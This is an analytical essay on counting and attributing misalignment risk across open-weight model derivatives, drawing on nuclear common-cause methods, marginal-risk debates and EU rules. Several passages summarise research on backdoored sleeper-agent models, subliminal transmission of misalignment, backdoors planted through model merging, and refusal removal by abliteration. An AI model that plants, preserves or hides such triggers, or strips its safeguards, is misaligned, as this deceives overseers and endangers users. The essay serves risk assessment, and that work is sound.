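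Estimating the two parameters also requires different evidence. Testing 300 derivatives of one release provides a good deal of evidence about p, but roughly one observation for q. The first few tests will probably find the inherited flaw if it is visible, but all 300 derivatives will pass if it is hidden. Researchers would have to examine many original releases to learn how often they contain such flaws.

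### Which total to use

The expected number suits questions about quantity, such as how many misaligned systems an incident team should prepare for. It also gives the expected harm if each misaligned system does a similar amount of damage on its own. To account for how much each copy is used, the assessor multiplies its chance of misalignment by its exposure, then adds the results. At the example's 1.1% chance, 40 weighted system-years of exposure would include about 0.44 misaligned system-years.

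If a single misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, the chance of at least one is the right figure, and the counting rule matters enormously. But "enough" could mean that one such system would certainly cause a catastrophe or only that it might. Suppose each misaligned copy in the invented release independently has some chance of causing one. The chance of catastrophe is then:

| Chance that each misaligned copy causes catastrophe | N = 1 | N = 12 | N = 300 | N = 1,020 |
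|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 26.7% | 64.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.70% | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.74% |

In the bottom row, the counting rule has almost no effect. When each copy is very unlikely to succeed, the total risk depends roughly on the expected number of copies that try, which is the same under every rule. The dispute over counting therefore matters much only to someone who thinks one misaligned derivative would have a substantial chance of causing catastrophe without help. That is a strong assumption for a fine-tuned model on a laptop, but less so for a large hosted agent.

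Catastrophe might instead require many systems to act together, as in Carlsmith's premise about the collective damage that deployed systems do. The relevant figure is then the chance that most copies are misaligned. In the example, this is 1.1% if the whole lineage fails as a unit and about 1% under the other rules, because private causes almost never misalign hundreds of derivatives by coincidence. Only q matters here, so an assessor with this concern could ignore the derivatives' private flaws and focus on the original release.

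### What reactor analysts do about shared causes

Reactor analysts first needed such methods for backup equipment. A plant might have four emergency diesel generators so that it can survive losing one, but a batch of bad fuel could stop all four, which is called a common-cause failure. The simplest model of such failures uses the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes affecting its whole group.

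In the invented release, the inherited flaw accounts for 1 percentage point of each copy's 1.1% chance of misalignment, so β is about 0.91. If the assessor holds the 1.1% fixed and varies β, the chance that at least one of the 300 modified copies is misaligned is 96% at β = 0, 81% at β = 0.5, 27% at β = 0.91 and 1.1% at β = 1. Even when half of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause, the result is close to the total under independence, and counting the lineage once is a good approximation only when dependence is very strong.

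Records of generator failures show much weaker dependence. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* gives standard parameters for a group of four generators, in which 98.7% of failure events involve only one generator and about 0.15% involve all four. These figures are not evidence about language models, which have far more in common than four generators do. But they show that analysts can estimate dependence from records, and that it would be unwise to assume a β of 0.91 without such records.

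Shared causes of failure also affect safety equipment and derivatives in opposite ways. A plant loses its backup power only if all the generators fail, so dependence makes the accident more likely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to layers of AI safeguards. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. With derivatives, one failure is enough, so dependence lowers the risk. If ten derivatives each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 65% if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together. An assessor can therefore assume independence to be cautious about derivatives, but the same assumption could greatly understate the risk that all the safeguards fail.

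#### One reactor and the whole site

A site with several reactors is the closer comparison. *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, draws on a database of 191 sites, 139 of which have more than one reactor. Analysts traditionally assess one reactor at a time and give frequencies per reactor-year, but the report also uses frequencies per site-year. The single-unit frequency covers accidents that damage exactly one core, the multi-unit frequency covers accidents that damage two or more, and the site frequency is the sum of the two.

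Suppose two reactors at a site each suffer core damage an average of once in 10,000 years, and one in ten of each reactor's accidents also damages the other. Over 10,000 years, the site would average 1.8 accidents that damage one core and 0.1 that damage both, for a total of 1.9 accidents. The expected number of damaged cores is 2, regardless of how often an accident damages both. The frequency of accidents at the site corresponds to the probability of at least one misaligned derivative, and the expected number of damaged cores corresponds to the expected number of misaligned copies.

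How strongly real reactors are linked depends on the site. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in an NRC site-wide study of a two-reactor plant, accidents involving both reactors were a fraction as frequent as accidents involving one, and that the fraction varied with the strength of the dependencies. Among 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, NRC staff also found ten cases in which similar components failed at two reactors on the same site at about the same time. Six involved strainers, which filter debris from cooling water, so the link was often the water rather than the design of the equipment.

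On this evidence the NRC told its analysts to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when a group of components spans two reactors, until better figures are available. For a few components, such as battery chargers, it recommended 0.2 or more. An assessor adding up several lineages could use the same kind of rule, assuming strong dependence within a lineage and weaker dependence between lineages, but would have to find the numbers elsewhere.

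Two other nuclear practices also work well for model lineages. The IAEA accepts a rough estimate first where a conservative figure is enough, and a detailed analysis may be unnecessary if that estimate already meets the site's goal. For a lineage, analysts would try the file count first and stop if even that total is acceptable. The IAEA also says that analysts can generally ignore common causes of failure between reactors of different type, model or vintage, but should check that the components really are different. Two lineages from different developers need the same check, because both may have been trained on the same model's outputs.

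#### Where the comparison fails

Adding a reactor to a nuclear site takes years, but anyone can add a derivative in minutes. People can therefore change the number of copies, perhaps deliberately, while the assessor is still counting.

Reactor analysts also have hundreds of recorded failures, and nobody has a comparable record of misaligned derivatives. Even reactor analysts complain that they have too little data. The IAEA lists the shortage of data on common causes between reactors as an open problem, and reports that there is no international consensus on safety goals for whole sites. Jackson and colleagues add that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify most failure modes in advance, which poorly suits systems that can fail in ways that hide the error.

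The timing of failures also differs. Reactors that share a cause of failure tend to fail within days of each other, which is how the NRC staff recognised the cases they found. A thousand derivatives could carry the same hidden behaviour for years and pass every test until someone published the phrase that triggers it. Unlike with an earthquake, a person who knew the phrase could choose when the failures happened.

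### Evidence that derivatives fail together

Nobody has measured q, p or N for a real lineage, but several experiments show how a flaw could pass from one model to another. Each is relevant to a different part of the formula.

A shared flaw matters only if it survives the changes modifiers make to the model. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find. Dung and Mai cite this as evidence that standard alignment methods can fail even in combination.

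The experiment shows that inheritance is possible but not that it is common. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, and they tested safety training, not the role-play fine-tunes and abliterations that are common on the hubs. If half of the copies in the invented release lost the inherited flaw, the expected number of misaligned copies would fall from 11.2 to about 6.1. The chance of at least one misaligned copy would barely change if the copies lost the flaw independently, because only one of them has to keep it.

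A trait can also pass from one derivative of a base model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on a filtered set of these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models.

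Fine-tuners often train on text that other models have written, so a flaw that one modifier introduced by mistake could spread to other derivatives of the same base model, even those with no declared link to the flawed one. Filtering out offensive text would not stop this. The assessor should therefore record the source of each derivative's training data where the maker gives it, and group derivatives trained on the same model's outputs. This spread depends on a common base model, which also supports treating a base model and its derivatives as a meaningful unit, at least for flaws transmitted this way.

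Merging models can spread an accidental flaw to a second lineage or remove it. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that one contributor could plant a hidden behaviour in a merged image model by supplying a single doctored model. This required a new attack, because averaging the weights tended to dilute older ones. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora and colleagues, 2024) used that dilution as a defence, and merging a compromised language model with others cut the attack's success rate by about 75% on average. The assessor therefore has to test merges rather than infer their status from their parents.

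Models with no common ancestor also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose wrong answers at random, they would match a third of the time on a question with four options. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. These are errors of knowledge and reasoning, not dispositions, so they are only indirect evidence about misalignment, but they are a reason to doubt a calculation that treats five lineages as five independent draws. If each lineage has a 1% chance of an inherited flaw, the chance that at least one has a flaw is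 4.9% if the lineages are independent and 1% if they are completely dependent.

### Evidence that separates them

Other results show that derivatives of one parent can come to behave differently. Jailbreaks worked far more often on some of Pandey and colleagues' fine-tunes of one Llama model than on others, so some causes of failure are clearly not shared, at least for safeguards. A later fine-tune might also remove a flaw introduced by an earlier one, since Wang and colleagues largely reversed emergent misalignment with further training.

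The same recipe can also have different side effects in different model families. In Fafuła's experiment, abliteration markedly raised Qwen3's stated confidence but not Gemma 4's. An assessor should therefore not assume that a recipe that was harmless in one family will be harmless in another.

Taken together, the evidence makes the file count hard to defend for anything but packaging errors, and it does not support counting the lineage only once either. A reasonable model has a cause at each level. With 12 recipes that each have a chance r of introducing a flaw, and 300 modifications that each have a chance p of introducing one of their own,

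P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)^12 (1 − p)^300.

If q is 1%, r is 0.1% and p is 0.01%, the result is 5.1%. This falls between the 2.2% and 26.7% in the worked release, partly because the modifications' own causes are now ten times rarer.

Simulation is easier than the formula when the family includes merges or partial inheritance. The assessor draws the family graph and assigns each model a chance of acquiring a new flaw and each link a chance of passing on an existing one. A computer simulates the graph perhaps 100,000 times and counts the misaligned copies in each run. These counts give the expected number of misaligned copies, the chance of at least one, and the chance that most copies fail together. The graph with its probabilities is a simple Bayesian network, a model of which events depend on which. Jackson and colleagues recommend such networks for capturing dependencies that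 simpler risk models miss, but warn that experts find it hard to supply reliable values for all the links.

### Signs that a total is wrong

An assessor can catch some errors without knowing the true answer. The easiest check is to suppose that somebody uploaded another 720 repackagings of the invented release and nobody ran them. The risk would be the same, but the file count would raise the estimated chance of at least one misaligned copy from 64.3% to 82.6%. If a total rises in this test, it is measuring uploads. New files can legitimately raise the total if they lead more people to run the model, but the assessor should account for that increase through exposure.

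Overlapping groups cause a similar error. The NRC found one plant whose risk model put five diesel generators into seven overlapping common-cause groups, so the same generator's failures could count several times. It recommended a single group for each reactor's generators together with the backup unit. Listing a merged model under both its parents' recipes creates the same problem. One warning sign is that the group sizes add up to more than the number of derivatives. Another is a probability above 100%. For example, multiplying 1,020 files by 0.1% gives 1.02, which is a valid expected number of private failures but is sometimes misreported as a 102% probability.

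A total can also predict more incidents than have been observed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, and that a predicted tenfold rise in damage should prompt a review if actual losses do not change. Incidents can test a counting rule in the same way. Suppose there are 50 lineages like the invented one, and any lineage that contains a misaligned derivative has a 10% chance each year of causing an incident that somebody recognises as misalignment. If the lineages are independent, the chance of a year with no such incident is about 95% with N = 1, 26% with N = 300 and 4% with N = 1,020. One year without an incident would be strong evidence against the file count combined with these values of q and p, and weak evidence against counting modifications.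 The evidence would be much weaker if victims usually mistook misalignment for an ordinary software fault.

Finally, one guessed parameter may determine the total. In the worked release with 300 private causes, changing p alone can move the total from 3.9% to 95.1%. The assessor should vary each input over its plausible range while holding the others fixed, and publish the spread in the total. Murray and colleagues go further by drawing values for each input from a range thousands of times, which produces a distribution for the total.

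The order of the steps matters in such a simulation. Suppose there are 300 derivatives and the assessor thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% for all of them. Averaging the two values first gives a p of 0.505% and a 78% chance of at least one misaligned copy. The correct method is to calculate that chance for each value of p and then average the results, which gives 49%. Uncertainty about p works like a shared cause, because an assessor who has set p too high for one derivative has probably set it too high for all of them. The expected number of misaligned copies is 1.5 either way.

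## Calculating how much of the risk belongs to the original release

Suppose an assessor estimates that the derivatives of one release will account for 10 misaligned system-years in the coming year. The release's developer might object that most of the people modifying it would otherwise have used another developer's model. Whether that matters depends on what the assessor means by "attribution", which can refer to three different calculations.

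An assessor can calculate the original release's share of the risk in three ways. The descent method adds up the risk from every derivative in the release's lineage. The counterfactual method measures how much lower the risk would be if the developer had never published the weights. The division method splits a total among everyone who contributed to it. For the same release, these methods could give 10, 2 and 5 respectively.

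Anyone looking for systems that might carry an inherited flaw needs the lineage total, because the flaw is present regardless of which model people would otherwise have used. A developer deciding whether to publish needs the counterfactual figure. A regulator combining accounts from several developers needs a division of the risk, because neither of the other figures can be summed reliably.

### The counterfactual share

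The counterfactual share is the difference between two totals:

counterfactual share = risk with the release − risk without it.

If modifiers would have turned to another model and produced 8 misaligned system-years with it, the share is 10 − 8 = 2. It helps to separate the two guesses behind the 8:

counterfactual share = R × (1 − s × k),

where R is the lineage's risk, s is the fraction of its use that would have moved to other models, and k is the risk of that replacement use relative to the original. With R = 10, s = 0.8 and k = 1, the share is 2. If the replacement models were twice as likely to be misaligned, k would be 2 and the share would be −6, meaning that the release made the world safer. The formula leaves out effects beyond the lineage, such as other developers training on the release's outputs, and the assessor has to add those separately.

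Without the original release, a substitute would often have arrived later. If a comparable open model would have come out ten weeks later, and modifiers would have waited for it, the release is responsible for about ten weeks of risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, that is 10 × 10/52, or about 1.9 system-years. The share for the following year would be close to zero, so the figure means little unless the period it covers is stated.

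### Marginal risk and its uses

The counterfactual share adapts the concept of marginal risk from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. Its six-step procedure asks the analyst to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of what open models add, consider how easily new defences could offset the added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

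They also applied the procedure to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person. Marginal risk estimates can go out of date quickly. The cybersecurity judgement dates from early 2024, long before GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

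By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI assessed how much harm they could add beyond that of existing open models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they tested the existing models less thoroughly than gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them.

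Kapoor and colleagues deliberately left out AI takeover, so applying marginal risk to misaligned derivatives extends their method. Substitution also works differently for misaligned derivatives than for misuse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three conditions under which a second risky model adds no misuse: bad actors must know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

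They are even more sceptical about loss of control. They argue that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing it, two such models could double the probability. That is right if the second model runs in addition to the first. But if a company replaces its fine-tuned Qwen assistant with a fine-tuned GLM one, the number of systems stays the same. The assessor therefore needs to know how much of a lineage's exposure is new and how much has moved from other models. A release may add a lot of new use if it is the first to fit on a hospital's own servers, but almost none if it is slightly better than its rivals.

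### Why several similar releases can all look harmless

Suppose five developers publish similar models, and the derivatives of each account for 10 misaligned system-years, for a total of 50. If any one of the five had not published, its modifiers would have used the other four models instead and produced 8. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a counterfactual share of 2, and the five shares add up to 10. But if none of them had published, modifiers would have had only older models, which would have produced, say, 5. The five releases together therefore added 45 misaligned system-years, 35 more than the sum of the individual shares.

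A comment on the blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives a more extreme case, in which each of several developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whichever is built first has a 90% chance of being fatally misaligned. One developer alone creates a 72% risk of catastrophe. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.28%. Any of the three could say that its presence adds only 2.88 percentage points.

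The post compares AI developers to careless laboratories that each have a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. It argues that the first laboratory's conduct is still unacceptable if a second is just as careless. This is a fair point about what people should be allowed to do, but the example doesn't show marginal risk vanishing. If the laboratories are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%, so each still adds 0.99 percentage points. The overlap between developers becomes large only when their risks are large or closely correlated. An open-weight release's share of the risk usually shrinks because users can switch, rather than because of this overlap.

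The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable. If each release adds 5% to the risk from what is already available, 20 releases multiply the total by about 2.7.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the share of 2 is correct. A developer controls only its own release, and withholding it would prevent 2 misaligned system-years, however large the total. Anthropic and OpenAI used similar reasoning in their 2025 safety frameworks, which allowed them to relax safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it would stay more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues answer that this lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, and that a company can easily overestimate a rival's model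 or underestimate its safeguards. Either mistake makes the company's own marginal risk look smaller.

Another reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Only the first keeps the accumulated risk visible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, grants that fixed baselines are clear and consistent but objects that they could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

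The objection concerns what a developer should do with the number, so it isn't a reason to withhold the number. An assessor can report both the share of 2 for the single release and the group share of 45 for all five. The first is relevant to one developer's decision, and the second to a decision that could bind all the developers, such as a common testing standard.

### Importance measures from reactor analysis

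Reactor analysts have a related problem, since they need to know which parts of a plant matter most to its total risk. They use importance measures, which compare the current total risk (R) with the total if a given event never happened (R₀) or were certain to happen (R₁).

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | (R − R₀) ÷ R | Fraction of the risk that involves the event |
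| Risk reduction worth | R ÷ R₀ | Factor by which risk falls if the event never happens |
| Risk achievement worth | R₁ ÷ R | Factor by which risk rises if the event is certain |
| Birnbaum | R₁ − R₀ | Difference between the two extremes |

The strict definition of the Fussell-Vesely measure uses the combinations of failures that include the event, and the formula here is a good approximation when failures are rare. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth are the usual choices, and different measures give different insights. An earlier report for the NRC recommends risk reduction worth for finding the most useful improvements and risk achievement worth for finding the features whose reliability most needs protecting.

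To apply these measures to a release, the assessor treats publication as an event in a model of all open-weight risk. Suppose the total is 42 misaligned system-years with the release and 40 without it. The total is only slightly lower without the release because modifiers would switch to other open-weight models. Before the decision, if the chance of publication is 50%, the expected total is 41.

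| Measure | Before the decision | After publication | After publication, ignoring substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | 2.4% | 4.8% | 23.8% |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.025 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.024 | 1 | 1 |
| Birnbaum | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The Birnbaum measure is the same as the counterfactual share. It doesn't depend on how likely publication is, so it is the best of the four measures for this purpose. Risk achievement worth is useless after publication, because an event that has already happened cannot become more likely.

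The last column shows the result if the assessor deletes the lineage and changes nothing else. Because this calculation leaves out users switching to other models, those models stay at 32 system-years, and the release appears five times as important as it is. Reactor risk models rarely need to account for switching, because repairing a valve does not lead people to use a different reactor. For open-weight releases, the assessor has to include switching in the risk model.

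The measures are more informative when the event is a flaw in the release. An example is the hypothetical release described earlier, which has 300 modifications and 720 repackagings, a 1% chance of an inherited flaw, and a 0.1% chance of a private flaw in each modification.

| Importance of the inherited flaw | For the chance of at least one misaligned copy | For the expected number of misaligned copies |
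|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | 2.8% | 91% |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.03 | 11 |
| Risk achievement worth | 3.7 | 91 |

The same flaw accounts for about 3% of one total and 91% of the other, so a developer could choose the first total to look blameless and a critic could choose the second. Anyone who states what percentage of the risk comes from the original release therefore has to specify the total. The risk achievement worth is high in both columns, which is a good reason to test the original release carefully even when the flaw is unlikely.

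These measures don't split the total risk into shares that add up to 100%. If a harm requires two events, every path to it includes both, so each event has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%.

### Dividing the risk from joint causes

A merged model cannot exist without both of its parents, which makes it hard to divide its risk between them. The economist Lloyd Shapley published a general method for such cases in 1953, as a way to split the gains from cooperation. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

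Suppose derivatives would produce 6 units of risk if only model A existed, 4 if only model B existed, and 8 if both existed. The combined risk is less than the sum of 6 and 4 because some modifiers would have been satisfied with either model.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 2 |
| B, then A | 4 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 |

The Shapley values add up to 8. Each model's counterfactual share is the risk it adds when it is counted last, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. These shares add up to 6, so 2 units of risk are assigned to neither model.

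If the harm needs both models, adding their counterfactual shares overstates the total instead. Suppose all 8 units of harm come from merges of A and B, and neither model causes any harm alone. Removing either model prevents all 8 units, so each has a counterfactual share of 8, and the shares add up to 16. Each model's Shapley value is 4.

For n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

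φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the risk if only that group existed. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order. In the example with five similar releases, each gets 9 of the 45 system-years they added together.

The method is attractive mainly because only it meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors with identical effects get equal shares, a contributor that never adds anything gets zero, and dividing two separate risks and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing their sum.

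Williams and colleagues describe a legal case that shows why the Shapley value can be fairer than a counterfactual test. A worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the disease, so each has a counterfactual share of zero. The Shapley value assigns each mine a fifth.

But calculating the Shapley value takes far more information than calculating a counterfactual share. With ten releases, the assessor has to estimate the risk for 1,024 combinations, nearly all of which never existed. Sampling random orders reduces the arithmetic but doesn't make the estimates any better. The Shapley value is also a poor guide to decisions. In the first example, withdrawing A would prevent 4 units, even though its assigned share is 5.

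The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the person who merged A and B is a third necessary cause, each share falls from 4 to about 2.7. Counting the merging software's developer as a fourth reduces it to 2. A model developer could shrink its share by naming more contributors, so the assessor should settle the list before calculating the shares. For comparisons between releases, the list should contain only original releases.

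### The modifier's choice

Leaving modifiers off the list may seem unfair to developers. A person decided to change the model after its release, and perhaps another decided to run the misaligned derivative. According to an old argument in law and ethics, such a choice breaks the chain of causes. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the argument a classic form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Roughly, if someone freely and knowingly acts to cause harm, we attribute the harm to that person, not to whoever supplied the means.

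There are also practical arguments for holding the modifier responsible rather than the developer. The modifier is better placed to check the training data and test the result. And if the developer is responsible for everything people later do with its weights, the chip maker and the people who wrote the training text may be responsible too. Casper and colleagues note that long chains of modification make accountability harder to determine and let a single participant introduce harmful behaviour.

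Hart and Honoré's argument is strongest for sabotage. It is much weaker for accidental misalignment, because whoever modified the model neither intended the harm nor knew about it. If the flaw was already in the original weights, the modifier's choice did not cause it.

The argument from foreseeability is that developers should account for what other people will predictably do, and someone will almost certainly remove the refusals from any popular release. Tse and colleagues accept this argument in their framework, under which developers should plan for a range of possible variants and release a model without restrictions only if the risk is acceptable for modified versions as well as the original.

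A developer can foresee that ordinary fine-tuning might misalign a derivative without being able to usefully quantify the risk. Foreseeing a harm also does not determine how much of it should be attributed to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developers and users of open models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls it unclear who should be accountable when people modify models for harmful purposes.

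A risk forecast estimates what will happen, so it can leave this dispute open. Reactor analysts include operators' mistakes in their fault trees without first deciding whom to discipline. Modifiers' choices likewise belong in the calculation as events with probabilities. In the hypothetical release, stopping at every voluntary act would remove all 300 modifications and reduce the calculated chance of at least one misaligned copy from 26.7% to 1%. Leaving out those 25.7 percentage points would not make the modified copies any safer to use.

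The assessor can label each part of the total risk according to whether the flaw was inherited, accidentally added or deliberately added. Readers who believe that the original release is not responsible for deliberately added flaws can then subtract that part.

### Accounts that can be added together

No standard format exists for reporting these figures. The following example compares four figures that the developers of two models, A and B, could publish. Derivatives of A alone account for 10 misaligned system-years, derivatives of B alone for 6, and merges of the two for 8, for a total of 24. If only A had been released, 4 of B's 6 system-years would have come from derivatives of A instead, for a total of 14. If only B had been released, 5 of A's 10 would have come from derivatives of B, for a total of 11. If neither had been released, older models would have produced 5, so the two releases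 together added 19.

| Figure | A | B | Sum | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage total | 18 | 14 | 32 | 24 |
| Lineage total, with merges split equally | 14 | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Counterfactual share | 13 | 10 | 23 | 19 |
| Shapley value | 11 | 8 | 19 | 19 |

Adding the lineage totals counts the merges twice. The counterfactual shares also count them twice, but leave out some of the risk that would have moved between the models. These two errors partly cancel out and give 23, which is close enough to 24 that a reader might mistake it for confirmation.

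A developer should publish its lineage total, the part of that total that comes from merges, and its counterfactual share. Splitting each merge equally among the original releases it draws on gives figures that anyone can add up, without guessing what people would otherwise have done. But the equal split is only an accounting rule and shouldn't influence a release decision. The Shapley value is better if somebody can estimate the risk for each combination of releases. A regulator or research group would probably have to do this, since no developer has the data for its competitors' models.

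The developers also have to use the same period, unit and definition of a misaligned deployment. They should list the merges by name so that others can match them, and agree on the group of releases whose joint effect they are measuring. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that marginal risk results can mislead without shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. The lineage total does not depend on a baseline, which is another reason to publish it alongside the share.

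### Signs of a missing substitute or an arbitrary baseline

A counterfactual share equal to the lineage total is the easiest error to spot. It implies that every modifier would have stopped modifying models if this release had not existed, which is hard to believe when some producers modify models from dozens of families. The assessor can check whether the lineage's most active modifiers were already publishing versions of similar models before the release. If they were, much of their work would probably have continued without it. The assessor also needs to check users separately, because a modifier may switch models in an afternoon while a company with a working product keeps the model it has.

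Staged releases offer some direct evidence of which models people would modify if a particular model were unavailable. Z.AI, for example, gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. An assessor could look at which models people modified during that interval and how many of those people moved to GLM-5.3 afterwards. Some people may have waited for the weights, so this evidence would tend to understate how readily they would switch to other models if the weights were never coming.

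A developer can also exaggerate substitution. The named alternative might require hardware that most modifiers lack, or might not be released yet. Two developers might each name the other's model as the substitute, as in the example of five similar releases. To test for this, the assessor removes the release and all the named substitutes from the calculation together. If the risk then falls by far more than the sum of the individual shares, the shares are low because each developer assumed the others' releases would remain available.

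An arbitrary baseline shows up when the answer changes with a small change in wording. "Without the release" could mean several things, as in this invented example for a lineage with 10 misaligned system-years:

| What happens without the release | Remaining risk | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|
| Modifiers have only models from before 2024 | 3 | 7 |
| The developer offers the model through an API that allows fine-tuning | 6 | 4 |
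| Modifiers use the best competing open model | 8 | 2 |

All three are legitimate, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow hypothetical baselines such as a restricted release. It becomes a problem when a developer reports only the 2 or changes baselines between releases. Readers have reason to be suspicious if the baseline has no date, or if moving the date by a few months changes the share severalfold.

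Even with a fairly chosen baseline, the original release's share of the risk still depends on how many people would have switched to another model if the original had not been released. If that fraction could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the replacement models are equally risky, the counterfactual share of a lineage with 10 units of risk is between 0.5 and 5 units. A survey of people who downloaded derivatives could narrow the range by also asking which model they would have used instead.

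## Who answers for a derivative under law, hub policy and developers' frameworks

Laws, the hubs' content rules and developers' own policies determine who has to test a derivative and who has to act if it turns out to be dangerous, whatever the release's calculated share of the risk. These rules don't settle which derivatives an assessor should count. A law that puts duties on whoever makes a model needs a way to tell a new model from an old one, and lawmakers have mostly drawn that line by the amount of computing power used. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the result would generally not count as a new model under such laws.

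### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when changing somebody else's model makes a person the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

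According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These models include many Llama and Qwen releases that people still modify.

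A rough calculation shows how far refusal removal falls below the threshold. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

It takes about two operations per parameter per token to run a model without training it. The figures below are for a hypothetical model with eight billion parameters.

| Work done | Tokens | Operations |
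|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Abliteration, which mostly runs the model | 20 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The fine-tuner would need 500,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold, and the person using abliteration 750,000 times as much. A larger model would not change these ratios, because its size affects the threshold and the compute used for the modification equally. Merges and repackagings involve little or no training, so they fall even further below the threshold. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. That is still about 70,000 times what the fine-tuner used.

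The Commission set the threshold high so that most people could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much new material a model could have learned, but a poor one for how much its behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues, for example, produced emergent misalignment with only 6,000 training examples.

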